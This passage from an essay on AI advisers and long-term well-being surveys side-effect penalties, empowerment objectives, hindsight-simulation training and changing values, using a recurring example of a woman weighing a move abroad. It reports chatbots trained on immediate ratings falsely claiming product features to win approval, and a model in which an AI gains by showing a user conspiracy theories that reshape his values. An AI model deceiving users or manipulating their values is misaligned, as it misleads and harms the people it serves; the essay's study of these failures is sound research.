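Another problem with equal weights is that futures Ana would never want count as much as those she treasures. Suppose going back to her old post matters so much to her that it deserves half of the total weight, with the other half spread evenly over the nine remaining futures. The penalty should then be 0.61w for a move that closes this future and two others, and 0.17w for a move that closes three of the others. The adviser applies 0.3w to both. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. That may well work, but the designer would then need to know how much Ana values each future, which is close to the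 list that the penalty was supposed to replace. Living abroad may also change which futures she treasures, and some researchers address this with a separate penalty on shifts in preference.

The number of futures is arbitrary too. In a gridworld, the squares and boxes determine what counts as a state, but someone describing Ana's life could split one of the three closed futures into five, according to which project she would run in her old job. Seven of 14 futures would then close, the penalty would rise to 0.5w, and the adviser would tell her to stay whenever w was above 20, even though her situation had not changed.

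A supporter could answer that exact weights hardly matter if most goals depend on the same few things, as the experiments with random goals suggest. This seems right for health, savings and the right to live in a country, which are useful for almost anything Ana might want, but it is much less convincing for her partner or an old friend. Few randomly drawn goals would require one particular friend, so a penalty based on them would protect Ana's savings much more than her friendships. A penalty based on attainable utility would also penalise the raise itself, because more money changes how well she could achieve nearly every goal.

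### The system's options and the person's

The agent in Turner and colleagues' experiments protects its own ability to pursue other goals. This makes sense for a factory robot, because its owners may want to redirect it and damage to the factory usually limits the robot too. But a chatbot can answer its next question just as well after Ana resigns, so her resignation would barely affect a penalty based on the chatbot's own lost options. A designer therefore has to measure what Ana could still do.

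That also changes the case for penalising gains. The worry about off-switches is that a machine might resist correction, and nobody needs to restrain Ana from having more choices. An increase in the adviser's own reach, such as access to her bank account, is therefore a reason for caution, but for Ana's options it makes more sense to count only the losses.

### Rewarding a person's influence over what happens

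Instead of penalising lost options, a designer can reward an assistant for increasing a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between her actions A and the later state S, starting from the present state s:

empowerment = I(A; S | s)

Mutual information measures how much knowing Ana's action reduces uncertainty about where she will end up. If she is equally likely to choose any of four jobs, and each leads to a different life, the mutual information is 2 bits. If two of the jobs lead to the same life, it is 1.5 bits, and if all four do, it is 0. The original definition of empowerment uses the pattern of choices that makes this figure largest. Recent work mostly uses *effective empowerment*, which uses the person's actual pattern of choices and is easier to compute.

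This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to know what Ana wants. But the measure doesn't account for which options she has. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could destroy one option and supply another without changing the total. If the move replaces Ana's old post with an equally distinct opening abroad, her empowerment stays the same, while relative reachability still counts the loss. Oddly, if she loves her job and would certainly choose it over the other three, her effective empowerment is zero, because her action is completely predictable.

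Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models in this way to help people write computer code. They reasoned that routine code is predictable, so a programmer who types it has little influence over the result. An assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where a real choice begins. The training works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
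2. Let a language model estimate how likely each possible length of the actual continuation was, given only the text before the cut.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that much and then stop.

The method needs no ratings from people. In simulations, where another AI model played the programmer, one of the trained assistants more than doubled the rate of solved problems compared with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try both this assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without telling them which was which. Most (78%) said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person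 against 333, and they were about half as long. Brevity may therefore explain the result as much as empowerment does. The session was also short and used competition-style puzzles, and the training never measures whether anybody has more options afterwards.

Under the same idea, Ana's adviser would fill in the visa forms and stop before the decision to resign, which seems a good division of labour. But a predictable action is more likely to be important in life than in code. Ana rings her mother every Sunday, so an assistant trained to take over whatever it can predict might offer to make the call for her.

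### What happens to everyone else

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on 5 × 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

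| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. Some stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left a bystander stuck in a corner behind a box, because freeing it did nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues think the goal-serving assistant in the last row froze the bystander because its movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant already expected random movements nearby and had less reason to stop them. The choice of objective made a large difference once the assistant was powerful enough.

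We can infer little about real households from the percentages, because they include losses of any size, cover three moves ahead, and come from layouts where boxes hem in the user from the start. Still, the mechanism applies well to Ana's partner, since an adviser rewarded for giving Ana more career choices gains nothing by protecting her partner's.

Empowerment can also detect a kind of harm that reachability misses. Suppose Ana's partner is allowed to live abroad only while Ana keeps the new job. Every future that was open to the partner may still be possible, but several now depend on Ana's decisions. The partner's empowerment would fall, but relative reachability could show no loss because it measures only whether a state is attainable.

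To remedy this, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the earlier assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. As a result, the user reached fewer goals. The sum weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Ana might accept a smaller raise for her partner's sake, but an adviser that made this trade without telling her would be making a decision that belongs to her and her partner.

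### Learning what cannot be undone

All three penalties assume that the system already knows, or can work out, which states it can reach from which others. An adviser could perhaps learn this from examples. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to give each state a score, h, that tends to rise as time passes. Breaking a vase is common and mending one is rare, so states with more broken vases come later on average and get higher scores. Walking across a room and back happens equally often in both directions, so it leaves the score unchanged. The penalty for a step is then:

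penalty = β × max(h(after) − h(before), 0)

The network had no built-in knowledge of vases or walls. On a 7 × 7 board with vases, the score jumped by about the same amount each time the agent broke one and stayed level while the agent moved without breaking any. In a puzzle where the agent can push boxes but not pull them, the score rose sharply when a box hit a wall.

The network learned from agents that moved at random, so it mostly learned what the world itself makes hard to reverse. From recordings of someone who repairs broken pottery, it would have learned that vases naturally go from broken to whole. People don't act at random, so records of their lives mix up what they can't undo with what they don't want to undo. Suppose 100 people leave permanent jobs to work for themselves and five return. The learned score would treat the change as nearly irreversible, even if everyone who tried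 to go back succeeded.

Age would also distort the score. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the board, the network relied on it and the score rose with every step, although the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. In data about people, anything that becomes more common with age, such as reading glasses or a paid-off mortgage, could look like a loss of options. A low score would not guarantee that a person could go back, either, because two states can have the same score even when there is no route between them.

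An adviser would learn more from records of people who left a post like Ana's and later asked for it back: how many got it, how long it took, and what they had to give up. Employers and job sites may hold some of these data. The adviser could use them to estimate how hard it would be for Ana to return, and she could judge for herself whether the raise is worth it.

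## Learning from how people judge advice afterwards

Someone who has lived with the results of a choice can report harms that no designer thought to list. Five years after moving abroad, Ana may say that she wishes she had stayed. In reaching that judgement, she weighs her friendships, her sleep and her partner's career by how much each matters to her. If an adviser learned from many such judgements, its designers would not have to list everything that matters or assign a weight to each lost future. This is the idea behind *hindsight feedback*, in which people judge advice after seeing its real or simulated results.

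If Ana can't go back, her own judgement of the advice comes too late to help her. She benefits only if the adviser has already learned from other people who made similar moves.

### Asking users to look back

The simplest way to collect such judgements is to ask people for them. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) suggest in *What are you optimizing for?* giving users a summary of what a recommender showed them over the past month and how they used it. After some reflection, users would rate how happy they were with it or how well it matched their goals. These ratings may differ from what people chose at the time, since many people say they watch more television than they endorse afterwards.

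Companies usually correct their rankings one problem at a time. They notice something like clickbait, pay people to label examples, train a program to recognise it and rank it lower. Stray and colleagues point out that this takes months or years and often starts only after the problem is widespread. A rating of the whole month could show that there is a problem before anyone has identified it, but wouldn't show what it is.

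They add that some technology companies already use versions of this idea, known as the "regret test". But the test that Nir Eyal promotes in Big Think's *Use the Regret Test to Promote Ethical Behavioral Design* is different, because users predict their regret. Before launch, a company shows a product to a representative sample of users and asks whether they would regret using it if they knew everything the designer knows. Their answers can expose a trick that the designer is hiding, but not a harm that neither the designer nor the users foresee, and people often misjudge how they will feel later.

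Surveys on a running platform can also come too early. Meta now trains the ranking of Facebook Reels, its short videos, partly on survey answers (*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). It asks users "How well does this video match your interests?" and offers five possible answers (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). A user can report that a video she watched to the end did not interest her, which viewing time alone would not show, but not whether she should have gone to bed an hour earlier. Meta reports that the change increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

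Few users answer surveys, so developers have to estimate the missing answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes earlier systems that use a user's behaviour to predict how satisfied she would have said she was. These systems still have some of the old problem, because they again treat behaviour as evidence of satisfaction.

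### Predicting a distant result from early signs

Another method is to measure what users do weeks or months later and train the system to predict it. Spotify has published details of a podcast recommender that works this way. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, start from the observation that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Their system values a recommendation as follows:

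1. An existing model predicts how the user will respond straight away, for instance whether she will play an episode.
2. The system works out how each possible response would change her history with that show.
3. A "stickiness" model predicts how strong a listening habit would follow from the changed history.

Suppose a trial lasts half an hour and a listening habit adds 20 hours over two months. A user has a 40% chance of trying show A, and 5% of those trials turn into a habit. The user has only a 20% chance of trying show B, but 30% of those trials turn into a habit. A system that counts only trials recommends A. Over two months, however, recommending A produces 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.05 × 20) = 0.6 hours of listening on average, and recommending B produces 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.3 × 20) = 1.3 hours.

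Spotify ran an A/B test, giving this method to one random group of users and its usual method to another. Over 60 days, the average listening time attributable to recommendations rose by 81% for affected users. A larger test found significant improvements across the whole app, although Spotify had changed only a small part of it.

A new show has no 60-day record to learn from. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) solves this by training a statistical model on the complete records of older shows to learn how the first days of listening relate to the whole period. For a new show, the model starts with a rough estimate and updates both the estimate and its uncertainty every day. The recommender then draws a plausible value for each show at random from these estimates and picks the show with the highest, so it sometimes recommends uncertain shows and gathers more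 data on them. In an A/B test, this did significantly better than the comparison system, and Spotify now uses the idea in recommendations for hundreds of millions of people.

A career adviser could do something similar. Whether Ana has made a friend after two months may strongly predict whether she will want to stay for five years. But the statistical model needs complete records before it can make predictions from early signs. Spotify can collect a complete record in 60 days. A developer who wanted to predict how people feel ten years after a move would need data on people who moved ten years ago, to cities and jobs that may have changed a lot since.

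### What "long-term value" usually measures

Spotify's system maximises listening, and nobody in the A/B test had to say whether the extra listening improved their life. YouTube similarly judged one of its learning-based recommenders by the time users spent watching, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes another live test on YouTube, in which the new system added up engagement over a set number of days ahead instead of considering only the next response. Both companies extended the period over which their systems counted rewards, but kept rewarding much the same behaviour.

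*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is typical. Companies mostly define long-term value as retention (users coming back) or sustained engagement, and treat these as signs of satisfaction. Optimising for them can fail to reduce problems such as addiction and weakened relationships, or can make them worse. Even a reward labelled as satisfaction may have little to do with how users feel. In *SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, the satisfaction reward is zero if the user rewords her search and otherwise depends on retention.

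In the model of impulsive and reflective selves, a user returns as reliably to a site that gives her one unit of welfare as to a site that gives her four. We can therefore use retention to identify the worst sites, but not to rank the others.

Retention is an even poorer measure for an adviser. Ana has no reason to ask again once a chatbot has helped her settle her question, but she may ask every evening if it leaves her anxious. Developers still use retention to judge chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) justifies training on users' "Love" reactions by noting that they correlate with long-term retention.

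Spotify's result still has some value. Someone who chooses a podcast for the tenth time has had nine chances to stop, so her choice is better evidence of what she wants than her first click. The result also shows that a company can train a large system on outcomes that take two months to arrive. The remaining task is to find an outcome to train on that people would endorse.

### Simulating the result before asking

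*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use hindsight in chatbot training without waiting for real outcomes. The method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows a judge the probable consequences of a piece of advice before asking for a rating.

Their argument begins with the person's utility after the conversation, which is the sum of later rewards with a discount for delay:

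U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A judge who rates the advice straight away has to guess U. The *foresight value* is the average of U given what she believes when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is the average of U given the predictions of a separate *world model*, a program that simulates what happens next.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way if the developer keeps the chatbot's claims out of the world model's input. The conversation then affects the hindsight value only through what the person does. Suppose a customer insists only on 8K resolution, and the shop has no television with it. If the chatbot falsely promises 8K, she will rate it well while she looks forward to her purchase and badly once she has unpacked it. Liang and colleagues point out that the world model may make mistakes without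 giving the chatbot a reason to lie, because the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

They tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A typical shopping example works like this:

1. A program picks a product and creates three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer can't.
2. A simulated customer with one absolute requirement questions the chatbot, then buys one of the options or nothing.
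3. In the hindsight version, the customer receives some information about the result, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such conversations, each with a different shop's chatbot, and says which service was more satisfying.
5. The researchers train the chatbot towards the kind of answer that customers prefer.

For each of the three settings, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for checking. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer and made all of them. To see whether people would agree, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

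Separately from the ratings, they scored how well each customer really did:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying something that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one example, two televisions have 8K resolution, one priced at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. A customer who needs 8K scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 for buying the more expensive one. A third television, priced at $1,010, had no resolution in its listing, but the chatbot that learned from immediate ratings claimed it had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot that learned from hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 television.

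The table gives the shopping results for one small model, Llama-2-7b, under two common training methods. DPO trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons. PPO first trains a separate model to predict the judgements, then has the chatbot try new answers to raise the predicted score.

| Training method | When the customer judged | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
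| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning about the result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning about the result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurants and courses, and hindsight feedback improved utility in both.

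Hindsight training did not need a very good world model. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the results, true utility under PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. The honesty also carried over to other tasks. On tests for made-up statements, Llama-3-8b's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training on shopping alone, but was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

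Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, assigning half to each. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. These choices determined the regret rate.

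| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that mostly served them well. The study is good evidence that immediate approval can hide serious harm and that a short delay can expose it. But the whole session took about five minutes, and participants did not buy real televisions.

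### What the shopping experiments leave open

Each customer knew exactly what she needed and said so, and the true utility depended only on that requirement and the price. The experiments therefore show that hindsight stops a chatbot from lying about whether the requirement was met, but not that it reveals drawbacks nobody mentioned, which was the reason for wanting Ana's judgement. To test that, customers would have to discover a problem the designers hadn't included in the simulation, such as a television being too big for the room.

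A simulation can't do this by itself, because the judge sees only the results the world model produces. If the model simulates Ana's salary and flat but not her friends, the simulated Ana will be content. Real people can report things the designer forgot, but somebody has to wait for the results.

People also rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In another of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight says only the $950 one does. The customer buys it and scores 0.81, the lower price divided by the price she paid. If she learns that its racks are adjustable but not that the $770 model's are too, she has no reason to complain.

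In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information. The same lack of information could bias an adviser on moving abroad. In the earlier example, moving now gave Ana an even chance of gaining 70 or losing 30. If 100 people like her move, about 50 regret it. If they stay, they never learn whether the move would have suited them, and perhaps ten wonder about it enough to report regret. An adviser trained to minimise the regret rate would advise all of them to stay, even though moving is better on average for anyone who can't wait and learn more.

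Asking people how much better or worse off they feel would help, because a rate counts a mild disappointment the same as a disaster. A simulation could also show the judge how both choices turn out, such as a year abroad and a year at home. This is an advantage over surveys, provided it portrays both fairly.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge limits to their approach. Asking the world model a simple question may not capture causes and effects that unfold in several stages, and the same result can be worth more to one person than to another. They suggest simulations that adapt to the situation and to the user's preferences.

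### Working out which advice caused the result

Ana's move takes much longer to judge than a television, which a customer can judge on the day it arrives. In the earlier example where the harm to her sleep and friendships grows every year, she is better off in each of the first three years than if she had stayed. The running total turns negative only in the sixth year, so a survey after one year, or even three, would record the move as a success.

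Liang and colleagues prove that a judge who sees enough of the future will make nearly the same comparisons as one who sees all of it. If she has seen n years, the remaining ones can change the difference between two options by at most:

γⁿ × (best yearly reward − worst yearly reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.95, then after one year the unseen years could still account for up to 95% of the largest possible difference, and after ten years, up to 60%. These are upper limits, and the effects of many choices will settle much sooner, but the proof offers little reassurance about careers.

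Even a judge who waits long enough faces the *credit-assignment problem*, which is working out which of many earlier actions caused a result. Suppose an adviser tells Ana to move in January, to rent outside the centre in March and to accept a promotion the next year. Five years later she is lonely. The cause may be the move, the long journey into town, the promotion or something the adviser had no part in. The pieces of advice also affect one another, since living in the centre might have made the move a success. Maystre and colleagues describe the same difficulty at Spotify, where suggesting a new show may succeed only if Spotify recommends it again later.

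They compare the task to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's health over a lifetime. A rule of thumb from statistics shows how bad this gets. To detect an effect reliably in a randomised test, each group needs about this many people:

16 × (standard deviation / size of effect)²

In the study of shopping chatbots, true utility differed by 0.59 between groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.75, so 26 people in each group would have been enough to detect the difference. If one piece of advice changed people's satisfaction with life ten years later by 0.02 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2, each group would need 160,000 people. For an effect of 0.2, which is more plausible for a decision as large as emigrating, 1,600 per group would be enough, but the developer would have to choose at random whom to advise to emigrate. Without random assignment, it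 would be hard to separate the effect of the advice from existing differences between the people who received it and those who didn't.

To overcome the problem, Maystre and colleagues assumed that recommendations help by building a habit with one particular show. The system then only has to predict future listening to that show. In their illustrative experiments, this assumption reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with methods that don't make it.

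This success suggests that someone will still have to list the later harms. Spotify's engineers had to decide what to track between the recommendation and the outcome before they could learn from long-term results, much as a designer decides which stock variables to model. A career adviser would similarly need intermediate measures, such as whether Ana sees friends every week and whether her partner has found work. The adviser could then use hindsight feedback to check the list and correct the weights. If people who score well on every measure still regret moving, the list is incomplete.

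There is also a practical difficulty with real results. By the time Ana can judge her move after ten years, the developer will have replaced the chatbot that advised her many times. (Living abroad may also have changed what she values, so that a different standard decides whether the advice was good.)

### An opt-in mode trained on how people fare

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in chatbot mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Chatbots could keep their present objective for summarising and coding, because people can judge those results at once. In the new mode, users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the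 user could always overrule it.

The mode would learn from results such as less regret, a clearer view of the problem and progress towards the user's goals. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, but weeks of it can put off an honest look at the situation. They describe three kinds of training signal that could pick this up, from cheapest to most expensive:

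| Signal | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Markers in single answers | Score whether an answer, for example, helps the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side | Researchers must show that the markers predict good results |
| Predicted outcome | Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will end | Somebody must first define a good ending |
| Comparison of whole histories | Prefer conversations that led to less regret or more clarity | Collecting the outcomes takes time |

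Predicting the outcome after each answer can ease the credit-assignment problem within a conversation. Suppose the predicted chance of a good ending starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.5, 0.4 and then 0.8 after three answers. If each answer's reward is the change in the prediction, the answers earn +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4, and training can distinguish the helpful answers from the unhelpful one. The rewards add up to 0.5, the difference between the first and last predictions, so the chatbot gains nothing by lowering the prediction in order to raise it again. But Anderson and colleagues stress that this technique only spreads a reward over the answers and doesn't determine what the reward should measure.

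To measure the outcomes themselves, they suggest asking voluntary follow-up questions days or weeks later, and using the answers first for evaluation and then, if the answers prove valid, for training. Established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale could supplement questions about the particular decision. They accept that such data are noisy and sensitive, and ask developers to collect as little as possible. They reply to critics that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, that this also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits the effect.

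This is a reasonable reply, and making the mode optional answers much of the objection about paternalism. But it also makes the mode's effect harder to measure. People who choose a coach may already be more determined to change than people who don't, and those who answer a survey a month later may differ from those who ignore it. If users of the mode do better, a developer can't conclude that the training helped. A better test would offer the mode to a random half of the people who ask for it and make the others wait.

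Follow-ups also usually go to the person who asked for advice. If Ana thrives abroad while her partner can't find work, she may still rate the advice highly. Anderson and colleagues want additional constraints to address harm to others. A developer could also ask the partner, with both people's consent, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each answer.

No developer appears to have published a chatbot trained on what its users reported weeks or months after taking its advice. Anderson and colleagues say that existing research programmes do not make long-term well-being a target of training. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, similarly conclude that researchers increasingly document AI's long-term effects on people, but developers have yet to build this evidence systematically into training objectives. They attribute this partly to the research methods, because diaries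 and studies that follow the same people for years are hard to scale up and usually produce results after the developer has finished the model.

Incentives may matter as much. Anderson and colleagues note that companies that charge by use or aim for retention earn more when conversations continue, even if the user would be better off with fewer. A developer could start small with questions that resolve within weeks, such as how to raise a problem with a flatmate, and check whether the answers people liked at the time are the ones they are glad of a month later.

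## When the choice changes what the person values

Hindsight feedback assumes that the person judging the advice has the same values as the person who asked for it. Ana's values may change after her move. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new society. Suppose Ana now cares most about her old friends and her home city, so overall she rates life abroad at −5 a year compared with staying. After a year abroad, she would care more about independence and her work, and would rate the same life at 8.

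If she stays, she keeps her present values and is glad she stayed, and if she goes, she is soon glad she went. She would approve of the adviser's recommendation in a survey five years later, whichever it was.

A person may also regret whichever option they choose. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would fall short of them, so she would wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. Since she would regret either choice, an adviser can't help her by minimising regret.

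A person can change their mind without changing their values. If Ana warms to the city because she finds that it is safe, she has learned a fact, and her later judgement is better informed. If she stops noticing the traffic, she has got used to it. In this example, her values have changed: she knows the same facts as before but gives them different weight. An adviser that sees only her rating rise from −5 to 8 can't tell which of these has happened, and the answer greatly affects how far it should trust the later rating.

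### Decisions too big for decision theory

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that ordinary decision theory does not cover such choices. She compared it to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She called a big decision *opting* if the person makes it in full awareness, will be transformed by it, can't reverse it, and continues to be haunted by the life they didn't choose.

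*Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) examines two of Ullmann-Margalit's arguments. One is that we judge whether a choice is rational by the person's own beliefs and values, but when a choice changes those beliefs and values, it isn't obvious whether to use the earlier set or the later one. Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. He hadn't wanted to have a boring man's preferences, but he approved of them once he had them. She asks who can say whether he chose correctly.

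She also argues that people can have reasons only within a framework of basic values. Those values resemble the axioms of a mathematical system, which nobody can prove from within it, so a person has no reasons for choosing one framework over another.

Ben-Menahem objects that people's beliefs and values are not organised like that. Just as scientists drop a theory whose predictions keep failing, people give up a cherished ideology when they see where it leads, as many did with communism. They don't have to step outside their own values to do this. Ana could likewise question her ambition because she noticed that putting her career first had made her lonely.

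A defender of Ullmann-Margalit can reply that Ana will see most of these results only after she has moved. The objection also doesn't undermine the story of the boring father, because Ana at home and Ana abroad could both examine their values carefully in light of experience and both be satisfied with them. So Ben-Menahem seems right that people can reason about their deepest values, but this does not give an adviser a standard for judging the move today.

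### Choosing what one can't imagine

Ullmann-Margalit notes that marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population. An adviser might therefore know a lot about how big decisions usually turn out. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that this knowledge can give the person making the decision what they need.

Paul's 2014 book calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like in a way nothing else could, and also changes her core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out the challenge to decision theory, which for Ana runs as follows:

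1. To compare options by expected value, she must put a value on each outcome.
2. The value of living abroad depends largely on what it would be like for her.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has done it.
4. She therefore has no value to put into the calculation.

In the economists' model, Ana didn't know whether she would get the 60 or the −40. On Paul's account she doesn't have those figures at all. (Someone who has already lived in three countries may have both, so whether a move is transformative depends on the person.)

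Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa object with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It still seems rational to look. By the same reasoning, if 90 of 100 people like Ana were glad they had emigrated, she would have a good reason to emigrate even if she didn't know what it would be like.

Paul replies that a person should make a choice this personal *authentically*, which requires her to assign the values herself rather than rely on other people's ratings. In a passage Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul accepts that people can sometimes decide rationally to have a child, but she argues that a person who has never had one can't do so by imagining the outcomes and assigning values to what they would be like.

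An adviser can collect the 90 reports, and many people would be content to rely on them, but they have two weaknesses. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that a general figure may not apply to the individual. In her example, half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, so somebody who might decline one can't rely on the 50%. The second weakness is more serious for Ana, because the 90 emigrants may be glad they moved only because living abroad changed their values, whereas the mystery box changes nobody's. If so, their reports show how the move looks to people who have already changed, but Ana wanted to know whether to become one of them.

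In the economists' model, the month's trial stay was a good way to gather information. It would still tell Ana something about life abroad, but it might also begin to change the values she uses to judge it.

### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew accepts that values change and proposes to count all of them. A person choosing now should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves:

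value of an option = sum over possible futures s of P(s) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

P(s) is the probability of s, U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities she has at different times in that future, and the weights α add up to 1. He averages the utilities but not the probabilities, because a rational person's present beliefs are already an average of what she expects to believe later, like Ana's 50% chance that the move suits her. Rationality doesn't require the same of values, so Ana can know that she will come to prefer life abroad without having to prefer it now.

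We can treat Ana as ten selves, one for each of the next ten years. The first, her present self, rates ten years abroad at −50, and the other nine rate them at 80. With equal weights, the move is worth 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 80 = 67. If her present self gets half of the total weight, the move is worth 15. If her present self gets more than about 62%, the move's value is negative and she should stay.

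The formula doesn't set the weights, and in some cases the right choice depends entirely on them. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He currently wants to, but knows that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. He should sign if only his present self counts, but not if only his retired self does.

Paul objects to the averaging itself because it needs a common scale, and utilities have none. Like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, they have an arbitrary zero and unit. Suppose Ana's present self has half the weight, but one unit on her later self's scale is worth only half a unit on her present one. The move is then worth −25 + 20 = −5 instead of 15, and the advice reverses. Pettigrew responds by scaling the utility functions to each other, which he calls "matching intervals". For example, if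 Ana is sure that a week of flu would be equally bad for her present and later selves, she can use it as a shared unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether such comparisons succeed as an open question, but notes wide agreement that future preferences can't count without them.

Pettigrew concedes that the average can also change with the amount of detail in the description, a problem he thinks he can solve. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which both rate at 0. Maura would rate a biopic at 3 and a political drama at −5, and is 75% sure that the film is a biopic. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure that it is a drama. Each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, so the average for "see the film" is 1, and they should go. But if they rate "see a biopic" and "see a drama" separately, each option averages −1,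 and they should stay at home. An adviser that averages the ratings of Ana's selves could reverse its advice in the same way, depending on whether it considers "a job abroad" or each kind of job separately.

### A reward function that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turns the philosophical puzzle into a model of what an AI system would do. Instead of the usual single reward function, a rule that scores each state, the model has one for each set of values the person might come to hold. At each step the system acts, and its action can change both the person's situation and her values. Every reward function then scores the result. The model does not specify which score counts, so the designer must choose.

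Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. By his original values, each showing costs 100. If the system shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and by his new values each further showing is worth 100. If it stops, he goes back to his old values. A designer who adds up the scores Bob would give at the time gets −100 for the first step and +100 for every later one:

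| Number of steps the objective counts | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| 1 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 10 | 800 |

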